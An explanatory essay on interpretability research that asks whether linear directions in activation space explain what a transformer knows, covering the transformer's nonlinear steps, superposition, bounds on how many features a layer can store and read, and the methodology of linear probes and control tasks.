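# Are linear representations the right unit for understanding what a transformer knows?

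## What a transformer computes, and what a linear representation is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and almost all such models use the transformer architecture. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does with a given text. A trained model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact by hand. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how models do this. Its researchers have to break the model into parts they can describe one at a time, and the kind of part they choose is the unit of their explanation.

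One popular unit for understanding what a transformer knows is the direction. As a transformer processes a text, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. In its shortest form, the linear representation hypothesis is that properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

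Activations, however, are the intermediate results of a computation. Attention and MLP layers turn each activation into the next, and much of what they do is nonlinear. Where those nonlinear steps occur partly determines whether a list of directions could explain what a model knows or would leave out the most important part.

### One token through one layer

The equations below simplify the notation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Our example prompt is "The capital of France is", and we assume that each word is one token. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector of d numbers. The residual stream at each position is a running vector that starts as this embedding, and every attention and MLP layer adds its output to it. The prediction comes from the last position, which holds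 "is". We write xᵢ for the vector at that position and xⱼ for the vector at any position up to and including it.

Before a layer reads the stream, modern models normalise it. The common version, LayerNorm, computes

LayerNorm(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d numbers in x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean projects x onto a hyperplane, and dividing by σ places the result on a sphere of radius √d. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the next two steps, x stands for the normalised vector wherever a layer reads the stream.

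An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a score between position i and every position j up to i, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions:

score: sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_h

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

output: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here d_h is the width of the head. W_QK is the product of two narrower learned matrices, query and key, and W_OV is the product of two others, value and output. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy something about France into the stream at "is". The layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to xᵢ. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions.

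The MLP layer then works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ

W_in maps the vector to a larger set of numbers, and the activation function g acts on each number separately. The results nᵤ are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron contributes its row wᵤ of W_out, scaled by nᵤ, and the layer adds the sum of these contributions to the stream. The next layer repeats these steps. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U maps the stream at "is" to one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

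A function is linear if the output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of the separate outputs, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Only some of the transformer's steps are linear, as described below.

| Step | Linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the normalised stream with a weight matrix | Yes | Matrix multiplication |
| Query–key product | No | It multiplies two activations together, so doubling both quadruples the score |
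| Softmax over positions | No | Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12; scores of 4 and 0 give 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Copying through W_OV, with the weights aᵢⱼ held fixed | Yes | A weighted sum of matrix products |
| Activation function g | No | With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, g(1) + g(−1) = 1 while g(0) = 0 |
| Writing to the stream and adding | Yes | Matrix multiplication and addition |
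| Normalisation | No | It divides x by a quantity that depends on x, so doubling x changes nothing |
| Unembedding | Yes | Matrix multiplication; the softmax after it is nonlinear |

Because of the linear rows, the logits are an exact sum of contributions from the token's own embedding, each head and each MLP layer, if one sets the last normalisation aside. Ferrando and colleagues describe how researchers use this sum to find the components responsible for a prediction. But each contribution is a nonlinear function of earlier activations, so the sum can show how much an MLP layer raised the logit of "Paris" on a given prompt, but not why the layer did so.

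James Golden goes further and writes every operation of the transformer as A(x)·x, a matrix applied to an activation. For a given input, this produces a linear system that reproduces the predicted output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. But the matrix A(x) changes with the input, so the nonlinearity is now in the rule that selects A, which is what we would want to understand.

The nonlinear steps also affect which units look natural. When one matrix directly follows another, we can rotate the vector between them and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the output, so no axis is special. An activation function prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately, which, according to Ferrando and colleagues, makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. No such function acts on each entry of the residual stream, which is one reason to search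 the stream for directions at any angle rather than for single meaningful coordinates.

### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that an activation may encode, such as "the text is French" or "the review is positive". A direction is a vector v in activation space, where only the vector's orientation matters. The dot product x·v measures how far an activation x extends along that direction. Several directions span a subspace, such as the plane spanned by two directions. Some features may need a plane rather than a line.

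The hypothesis grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. Subtract the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", add the vector for "France", and the result lies close to the vector for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" thus behaves like a direction for the relation "capital of". Generalised to all features, this becomes the picture of a linear representation, in which an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature:

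x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Linear accessibility means that a single dot product recovers a feature's value. It is a separate property, and an activation can have either property without the other.

To look for a direction, researchers usually train a linear probe. For sentiment, they run the model on positive and negative sentences, collect the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier of the form σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, and researchers take it as the direction of the feature. They then test the classifier on sentences not used to train it. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the label, but not that the model uses the information.

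At one point in the transformer the linear description follows from the equations. Write u for the column of W_U that belongs to a token. The two probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one compares them:

log [P(Paris) / P(London)] = x · (u_Paris − u_London)

The relative odds of two next tokens are therefore exactly a dot product with a fixed direction. Lee and colleagues trace the use of this identity to Park and colleagues (2024), who built a formal account of linear representation on it. Lee and colleagues stress that the derivation covers only the activation that enters the unembedding. But experiments have tended to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the identity does not guarantee it. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

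### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that "features are directions" doesn't specify how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak reading, that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong reading, that all or the vast majority do. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak reading but considered the strong one speculative, because however many features are confirmed to be directions, others could still be represented in some other format.

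The essay also separates the strong claim from an assumption that often accompanies it, that every direction has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation. The two are logically independent. For example, a network might use a direction to track how many times it has repeated some internal step, like a loop counter in a program, and that direction would not correspond to any property of the text. Only together do the strong claim and this assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely.

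The strong claim could at least be shown to be false. Lee and colleagues restate it as "all features" instead of Smith's "vast majority", so one counterexample refutes their version. They list several, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The same finding weakens Smith's original claim but doesn't refute it. In the discussion below the essay, Smith said stronger evidence would be a structure that clearly serves some function in the model's algorithm and is hard to describe as an operation on directions.

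The weak claim is much harder to refute, because a defender shown a feature that is not a direction can reply that it was never among the "some". Positive results do not add up to a general law either. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one group studied through noun pairs such as "king" and "queen" and another through biased sentences about nurses. A direction for one is no evidence of a direction for the other. A result on last year's model also need not hold for its successor. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis nevertheless rely on this weak form, many of them to justify a linear method that the researchers were going to use anyway. Smith later conceded that the evidence supported the claim that one can often find features with a direction, and that going from there to "some or many features" was a bit of a leap. In a later review of the essay, Smith was blunter about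 the strong claim and suggested that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim about linear representation should name the model, the location in it, the feature, and the test data. Changing the location, feature or data can reverse the result. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, answered 75% of one set of analogy questions correctly but less than 30% of a larger set. The effects of sentiment directions peak in the middle layers and decline towards the last. The choice of feature mattered when Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When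 the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

The survey also requires a claim to state which of two things it asserts. Formation concerns the path from the text to the activation: has the feature become linearly decodable there? Formally, a feature with true value y(x) is linearly represented at a location if some matrix W and vector b exist such that

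average over the data of loss(W·activation(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

for a loss function and a tolerance ε that the researcher has specified. Use concerns the path from the activation to the output: do later layers rely on the feature? The test is an intervention. One alters the feature in the activation during a run and checks whether the output changes as it would have done if the text itself had been different. A probe bears on formation, an intervention on use, and success at the first does not imply success at the second.

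This is a clear improvement. A researcher can still save a failed claim by choosing a looser ε or a different loss, but now has to do so openly. The formation test checks only accessibility, so an activation can pass it without being a sum of feature vectors. The definition of use covers only features that have passed the formation test, so a feature that the model stores in some curved format falls outside both halves of the definition, even if the model depends heavily on it.

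### Three senses of knowing

With formation and use apart, a sentence such as "the model knows that Paris is the capital of France" turns out to be ambiguous.

Saying that a transformer knows a fact, such as the capital of France, can mean that someone can decode the fact from an activation. To test this, a researcher takes the activation at the token "France" in a middle layer and applies a linear map, h_capital = W h_country + b, with W and b fitted on other countries. If the result matches the model's vector for "Paris", the fact is decodable from that activation, which is a claim about the formation of a representation.

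It can also mean that the model uses that activation. To test this, we could overwrite the activation at "France" with the corresponding one from a prompt about Italy and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

Saying that a transformer knows a fact can also mean that its weights let it produce the fact when asked. Knowledge in this sense is a disposition. The model has it even while processing unrelated text or not running at all, because weights persist between runs, whereas activations exist only during a run.

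A model can know something in one of these senses but not in another. Hernandez and colleagues (2024), as reported by Lee and colleagues, found that a linear map captures the relation between country and capital faithfully but fails for the relation between company and chief executive, even though the models had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues (2025) linked the difference to how often the two members of a relation occur together in the training data. Linear maps tend to work for frequent pairs and fail for rarer ones. A model can therefore name a chief executive on request, which is the third sense of knowing, without a simple linear map from company to person, which the first sense would require in its linear form. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the name from the activation. The reverse is also possible, because an activation can carry a decodable property that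 no later layer uses.

Smith develops the third sense further using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, may prefer move A to move B because a deep search gave A the better expected result. The program as a whole "knows" that A is better, but the reasons for the preference may not be written down anywhere in it. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that a system can compute something without representing it explicitly. How much of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way is an empirical question, and a catalogue of directions could not answer it because the catalogue would leave out tacit knowledge.

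### Two accounts of what a model knows

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sympathetically presents an account that explains knowledge by what activations contain. A text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in any of a hundred languages. To predict well after all of these, a model has to treat them as references to one thing. It can do so with a direction that responds to all of them, and more strongly than to anything else. Beckmann and Queloz count the direction as a representation only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour, not if it merely correlates with the bridge. In the survey's terms, they require use as well as formation. The account also fits the architecture, since layers communicate by adding vectors to a shared stream and reading it with matrices, and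 the final map to logits is linear.

The other account explains knowledge by the operations that produce and use activations. Suppose researchers find a direction for Arabic text. Smith asks how far this explains how the network recognises Arabic. A simple check for Arabic letters and something sensitive to grammar could both produce the same direction, but they would be very different kinds of knowledge. In the later review, Smith argued that this leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to ask how the feature comes to understand the concept. On this view, circuits are more fundamental than directions, which are sometimes by-products of them.

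The operations account has its own difficulty, because the equations above and the weights already specify every operation, yet nobody regards that as an explanation. To explain anything, the account has to group billions of multiplications into meaningful parts, and the easiest way to describe what a part does is often to name the directions it reads and writes.

The two accounts therefore exclude each other only in their extreme forms. A model could store every feature as a direction and still compute each one nonlinearly from the others. A commenter on Smith's essay suggested that MLP layers were an obvious counterexample to the strong claim. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but added that the hypothesis had been appealing because MLPs, too, might turn out to perform approximate manipulations of directions, with the remainder acting as noise. If that is right,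 the operations are best described in terms of directions, but if the remainder contributes to the computation, directions are not enough to describe them.

Even Beckmann and Queloz do not explain everything by directions. In their scheme, a concept is a direction, a fact is a learned connection between features, and a general principle is a circuit that replaces many memorised facts. The fact that Paris is the capital of France would therefore be a connection between two directions, which attention and MLP layers have to carry out. The first account has a readily identifiable unit, but there is no agreed unit for the second yet. Candidates include single neurons, trained substitutes for whole layers, and pieces of the weights.

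## Why features might be stored as directions, and how many a layer can hold

Training rewards a language model only for its predictions, not for storing features as directions. If many features are stored that way, something in the architecture or the training process must favour it.

### What the next layer can read in one step

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known argument for why a model might store features as directions. A neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with its weights, then applies the activation function. If the model stores "the text is French" along a direction, a neuron whose weights align with that direction can respond to French text. If the model used some nonlinear code instead, a single neuron could not pick the feature out, and the model would need extra steps to decode the feature before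 using it.

A simple layer also tends to produce directions. A neuron whose weights match some template fires more strongly the better the input matches, so its output scales a direction. Elhage and colleagues argue only about the format in which the model stores a feature. They do not claim that the feature is a linear function of the text, and recognising French, for example, may take many nonlinear steps.

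Nonlinear codes also tend to be sensitive to noise. Suppose a model packs two values, 0.37 and 0.52, into the single number 0.3752. This saves a dimension, but an error of 0.001 turns the number into 0.3762, which changes the second value from 0.52 to 0.62, an error a hundred times larger. By contrast, if we read a value along a direction of length 1, an error of size 0.001 in the activation changes the result by at most 0.001. The problem gets worse when many features are active at once, because they share the same dimensions and each can act as noise for the others. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a similar example. A code that stores the k largest values together with their indices needs only about k dimensions, but one corrupted index attaches a value to the wrong feature. Such a code also changes in jumps, which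 makes it hard to learn by gradient descent.

These arguments are about efficiency, so they allow exceptions. Elhage and colleagues accept that a model with several layers can build and read nonlinear codes, and they suggest only as an intuition that this is generally inefficient. A transformer with dozens of layers probably has room for an occasional extra decoding step, so the argument is strongest for features that the very next layer needs.

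### What training with softmax favours

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linear structure from the training objective. In its model, a text and its next token share a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, and the next word, "king" or "queen", determines both royalty and gender.

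As with "Paris" and "London" earlier, the log odds of two tokens are the dot product of the final activation x with the difference between their unembedding vectors. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model assigns the same odds to "king" against "queen" as to "man" against "woman". Then

x · (u_king − u_queen) = x · (u_man − u_woman)

for every such x. The two difference vectors must agree in all the directions that these activations span. Within that space, gender is a single direction.

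The condition of equal odds in every context holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts often are not. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second result, about gradient descent. When the context shows that the next word is male, the correct probability of "queen" is zero, and softmax approaches zero only as the gap between the two logits grows without limit. Gradient descent keeps widening this gap, which turns the difference vector towards the direction that best separates male contexts from female ones. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, so the difference vectors for all pairs end up parallel. The proof covers a simplified version of training in which the activations stay fixed and only the unembedding vectors change. In simulations, however, linear structure appeared even when the researchers generated the dependencies between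 concepts at random.

The model behind these proofs has no attention or MLP layers. Each context gets its own adjustable vector, as in a lookup table. The results, like the framework by Park and colleagues, therefore cover only the vectors that are multiplied together at the unembedding. Neither explains why linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues add that linear probes for times and places improve until about halfway through the network and then level off. If softmax were the main cause of linear structure, we would expect that structure to be clearest in the layers closest to the softmax.

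The theorems concern concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, whereas a sentiment probe tests for a property of the preceding text. Keeping such a property in the last layer is of little use unless it affects the next token. A decline towards the last layer is therefore compatible with the theorems, but the linear structure in the middle layers needs another explanation.

### What the architecture requires

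Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, propose an explanation that could apply at every layer. They assume that layers add their outputs to a residual stream, that the model uses the same weights at every position, and that it passes information through linear interfaces (the OV circuits and the unembedding). They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a fixed linear readout of such an interface recovers its value. Their theorem states that every communicable feature occupies the same subspace in every context.

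A linear readout takes the dot product w · x of the activation x with a fixed vector w. If two contexts give the same reading, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The readout therefore uses only the component of x along w, regardless of the context.

But the definition of "communicable" already includes linear decodability, so the theorem cannot explain why a feature is linearly decodable. It shows that if a model passes a feature through a linear interface to a fixed linear readout, the feature must have a consistent linear format there. How many features a model passes on this way is an empirical question. Saurez and colleagues say that features acting through the QK circuit may be exceptions, and they leave open when a feature needs one direction and when it needs several.

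Their experiment suggests that whether a network learns linear features depends heavily on the component that reads its activations. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced its linear unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the embeddings formed a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. A network with a nonlinear unembedding can therefore learn linear structure, but does not have to.

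Saurez and colleagues present this as an alternative to the explanation from training dynamics. However, the proofs by Jiang and colleagues also assume a linear unembedding, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. The experiment also counts against any general conclusion about transformers. Every MLP layer in an ordinary transformer reads the residual stream nonlinearly, so a feature that only later MLP layers use may not need a linear format.

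LayerNorm is nonlinear, but Saurez and colleagues show that it still maps a fixed direction to another fixed direction, unless the original direction has the same value in every coordinate, in which case subtracting the mean removes it. Only the strength of the feature changes with the context, because LayerNorm divides it by the standard deviation of the whole activation.

### Superposition

The main argument for linear storage in the middle layers is therefore efficiency. But a space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a model with a typical width of about 4,000 presumably has to represent far more than 4,000 features.

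According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. In a d-dimensional space, at most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the readings for overlapping features shift slightly. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, because few features are then active together and a nonlinear activation function can filter out the small false readings.

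Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks. They trained a network with a ReLU output to store five artificial features of varying importance in only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

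The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. If the directions have length 1, neighbours are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while the other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. When one feature is active with value 1, its own reading is 1 and no other reading exceeds 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies it correctly. If two non-neighbouring features are active with value 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same threshold would then select the absent feature and miss the two that are present.

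Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far results from such toy models carry over to real networks. Theorists have since tended to assume sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), for example, assumes that every activation is close to a sum of at most k feature vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

### Storing a feature and reading it

To work out how many features fit, we first have to say what counts as storing one. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", as if one brought the other with it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate the two. For m features, linear representation is the familiar sum x = f₁v₁ + … + f_m v_m with fixed feature vectors vᵢ. Linear accessibility requires fixed probe vectors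 bᵢ such that, for every text in some chosen set,

|bᵢ · x − fᵢ| < ε

Nothing in these definitions requires bᵢ to equal vᵢ. Take two features in two dimensions, with feature vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). They overlap, since v₁ · v₂ = 0.6. If the features have the values 2 and 1, the activation is

x = 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Reading the first feature with its own feature vector gives v₁ · x = 2.6, which is too high because the second feature interferes. The probe vectors b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25) give the exact values, b₁ · x = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and b₂ · x = 1. This works for any values of the two features, because b₁ is orthogonal to v₂ and b₂ is orthogonal to v₁. To avoid interference, each feature's probe vector must be orthogonal to the other feature's feature vector. The feature vectors themselves can overlap by any amount, as long as they are not parallel.

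The difference also matters when we want to change an activation, because a vector that reads a feature perfectly can be a poor choice for changing it. Adding v₁ raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding b₁ instead raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish feature vectors from probe vectors. Suppose we describe the same activations in new coordinates that double the first component. The feature vectors change in the same way, so v₁ becomes (2, 0) and v₂ becomes (1.2, 0.8). But the first component of b₁ has to be halved, giving (0.5, −0.75), to keep its readings the same. The cosine similarity between v₁ and b₁ therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.55. In general, if x becomes Ax, a feature vector v becomes Av, while a probe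 vector b becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀb.

The similarity between a probe vector and a feature vector thus depends partly on the coordinates. To compare them, we have to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The difference between the two kinds of vector is easy to overlook because both change in the same way under a rotation and software stores both as lists of d numbers. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that added probe weights and steering vectors to activations in the same way and compared their directions by cosine similarity. Such a comparison may be reasonable, but it relies on a choice of inner product that researchers often leave unstated.

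*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates Park and colleagues' framework, in which a concept has one direction among the unembedding vectors and another among the final activations, and a "causal inner product" converts one into the other. Park and colleagues reported that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions under this inner product. Lee and colleagues consider that evidence weak, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions.

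Saurez and colleagues used feature vectors as probes. They ran class names such as "mammal" through a model, subtracted the average over all the classes, and used the resulting vectors to classify examples that did not contain the class name. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy and sentences into six emotions with 52%, where guessing would give 17%. When they first trained a linear map to separate the class vectors, accuracy on the animals rose to 94%, and accuracy improved on six of the eight tasks. We would expect roughly this result if the feature vectors overlap and the map turns them into something closer to probe vectors.

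### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs for m features if at most k of them are active at once. The answer depends on whether the next stage decodes the features linearly or nonlinearly. For nonlinear decoding, a classical result from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) applies. Among all combinations of features that add up to the activation, the decoder picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value. With suitable feature vectors, this recovers every sparse combination exactly. Linear decoding, which uses one fixed probe vector per feature, needs more dimensions.

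For k = 10 and m = 1,000,000, with constants dropped and natural logarithms, the bounds are as follows.

| Decoding | Bound on d | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 115 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | about 1,400 |
| Linear, necessary | (k² / log k) log(m/k) | about 500 |

In all three cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the bounds support the idea of superposition. But the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k² for linear accessibility, compared with k for linear representation alone. A layer could therefore store a set of features as directions and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read them all.

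We can see where the k² comes from by constructing a set of directions that works. Each feature vector has random entries of +1/√d and −1/√d, and the same vectors serve as probes. The probability that two such vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so d of the order of (log m)/μ² is enough to keep every overlap below μ. With k features active, the total interference is at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps this below ε and gives d of the order of k² log m / ε².

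Proving that no arrangement can do much better is harder, because the probe vectors may differ from the feature vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all the dot products bᵢ · vⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The table has rank at most d because all the vectors have d dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if the rank is too low, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k in absolute value, which means that a pair of features interferes by more than that amount. The same argument applies to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each such subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that some probe interferes with at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading the same way. If a text activates exactly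 k of those features, the reading is off by more than ε, so linear decoding fails.

Garg and colleagues prove that this limit stays essentially the same when each probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, because such a function never reverses the order of two readings. They also note that the next layer has only as many probes as it has neurons. Even if a million features are accessible, one layer can read only a small fraction of them individually.

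However, this bound is a worst case, because it covers every possible combination of k features. Vompa instead asks how many dimensions are enough, with high probability, for one fixed set of active features when the feature vectors are random. The interference terms then partly cancel, so a d of the order of k log m is enough even for linear decoding. The difference is large with constants included. Take k = 10 and m = 1,000,000 again, and allow an error of up to 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature with value 1 from an absent one. The random construction by Garg and colleagues then needs about 22,000 dimensions to cover every combination. Vompa's formula, with no other noise and a failure rate of 1%, gives about 1,500, which is well within the width of current models.

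The smaller number is probably more realistic for ordinary text, since nobody chooses the text to maximise interference. But it rests on the assumptions that the directions are random and independent of how strongly the features are active, and training may violate both. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may therefore have similar directions. The overlap helps on most texts because each feature reinforces the reading of the other, but in a text about Christmas in July it could produce a false reading for December. Vompa's numerical tests used randomly generated vectors with up to 512 dimensions, so they check the formula but not whether real models meet its assumptions.

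Transformers may also use nonlinear decoding. A nonlinear decoder can read the strongest feature, subtract its contribution from the activation, and then read the next one with less interference. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a related kind of iterative decoding. A model that decoded features this way could pack them more densely than the linear bounds allow. A linear probe would then read some of them poorly, even though the model stores every one as a direction.

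## What a linear probe shows, and what it leaves open

Interference can make a linear probe fail, but a probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model computes. To judge a probing result, we therefore need to know what the researchers compared it with.

### From labelled text to an accuracy score

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) ran a typical probing experiment to test whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, represents the difference between reasoning problems and factual recall questions.

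Nabi used 200 mathematics problems, labelled as reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, labelled as factual recall. At each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from that activation, and tested the classifier on held-out inputs. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

At the best layer, Nabi's probe reached 99.75% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing yields 0.5.

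This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents the difference between reasoning and recall, because mathematics problems also look different from trivia questions. In the first version of the experiment, prompt length alone predicted the label with about 96.5% accuracy. After Nabi matched the lengths, that figure fell to 65%, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still reached 96%, so the probe beat it by less than four percentage points. When Nabi assigned the labels at random, the probe scored 49%, which rules out a fault in the procedure but not the possibility that the probe relies mostly on vocabulary.

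Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. We need a baseline to judge whether an accuracy of 87.8%, Belinkov's example, is high or low. Researchers have compared probes with always guessing the most common label, with probes on simpler representations such as static word vectors, and with probes on the same network with random weights. Probes on random networks often do much better than guessing, because even a random transformation preserves a lot of information about its input.

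### How powerful a probe may be

A probe can also learn the task itself. For example, a probe trained to predict parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun if the activation identifies the word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags as a control task. Since the tags follow no rule of grammar, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

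"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech and, in a separate task, find the word it grammatically depends on. The control task for the second attaches each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the rule chosen at random for each vocabulary item.

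| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it also memorises far better, so we can't credit the gain to ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

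Accuracy on a control task does not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that replaces the separate classifier with prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on part of speech, although other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective method. This conflict led the researchers to question whether accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. To look up a random tag, a probe first has to recover the word from the activation, so part of the accuracy depends on how clearly the activation encodes the word. Belinkov adds that random tags suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences.

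Researchers now adapt the control to whichever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

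Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes because they want to find information that is easy to access. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activation contains. But no activation can contain more information about a property of the text than the text itself does. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A high score is then weak evidence of what the model has worked out.

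In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Both the probe's errors and its complexity add to the total, so a property that requires a complex probe counts as less accessible even if the probe gets every label right.

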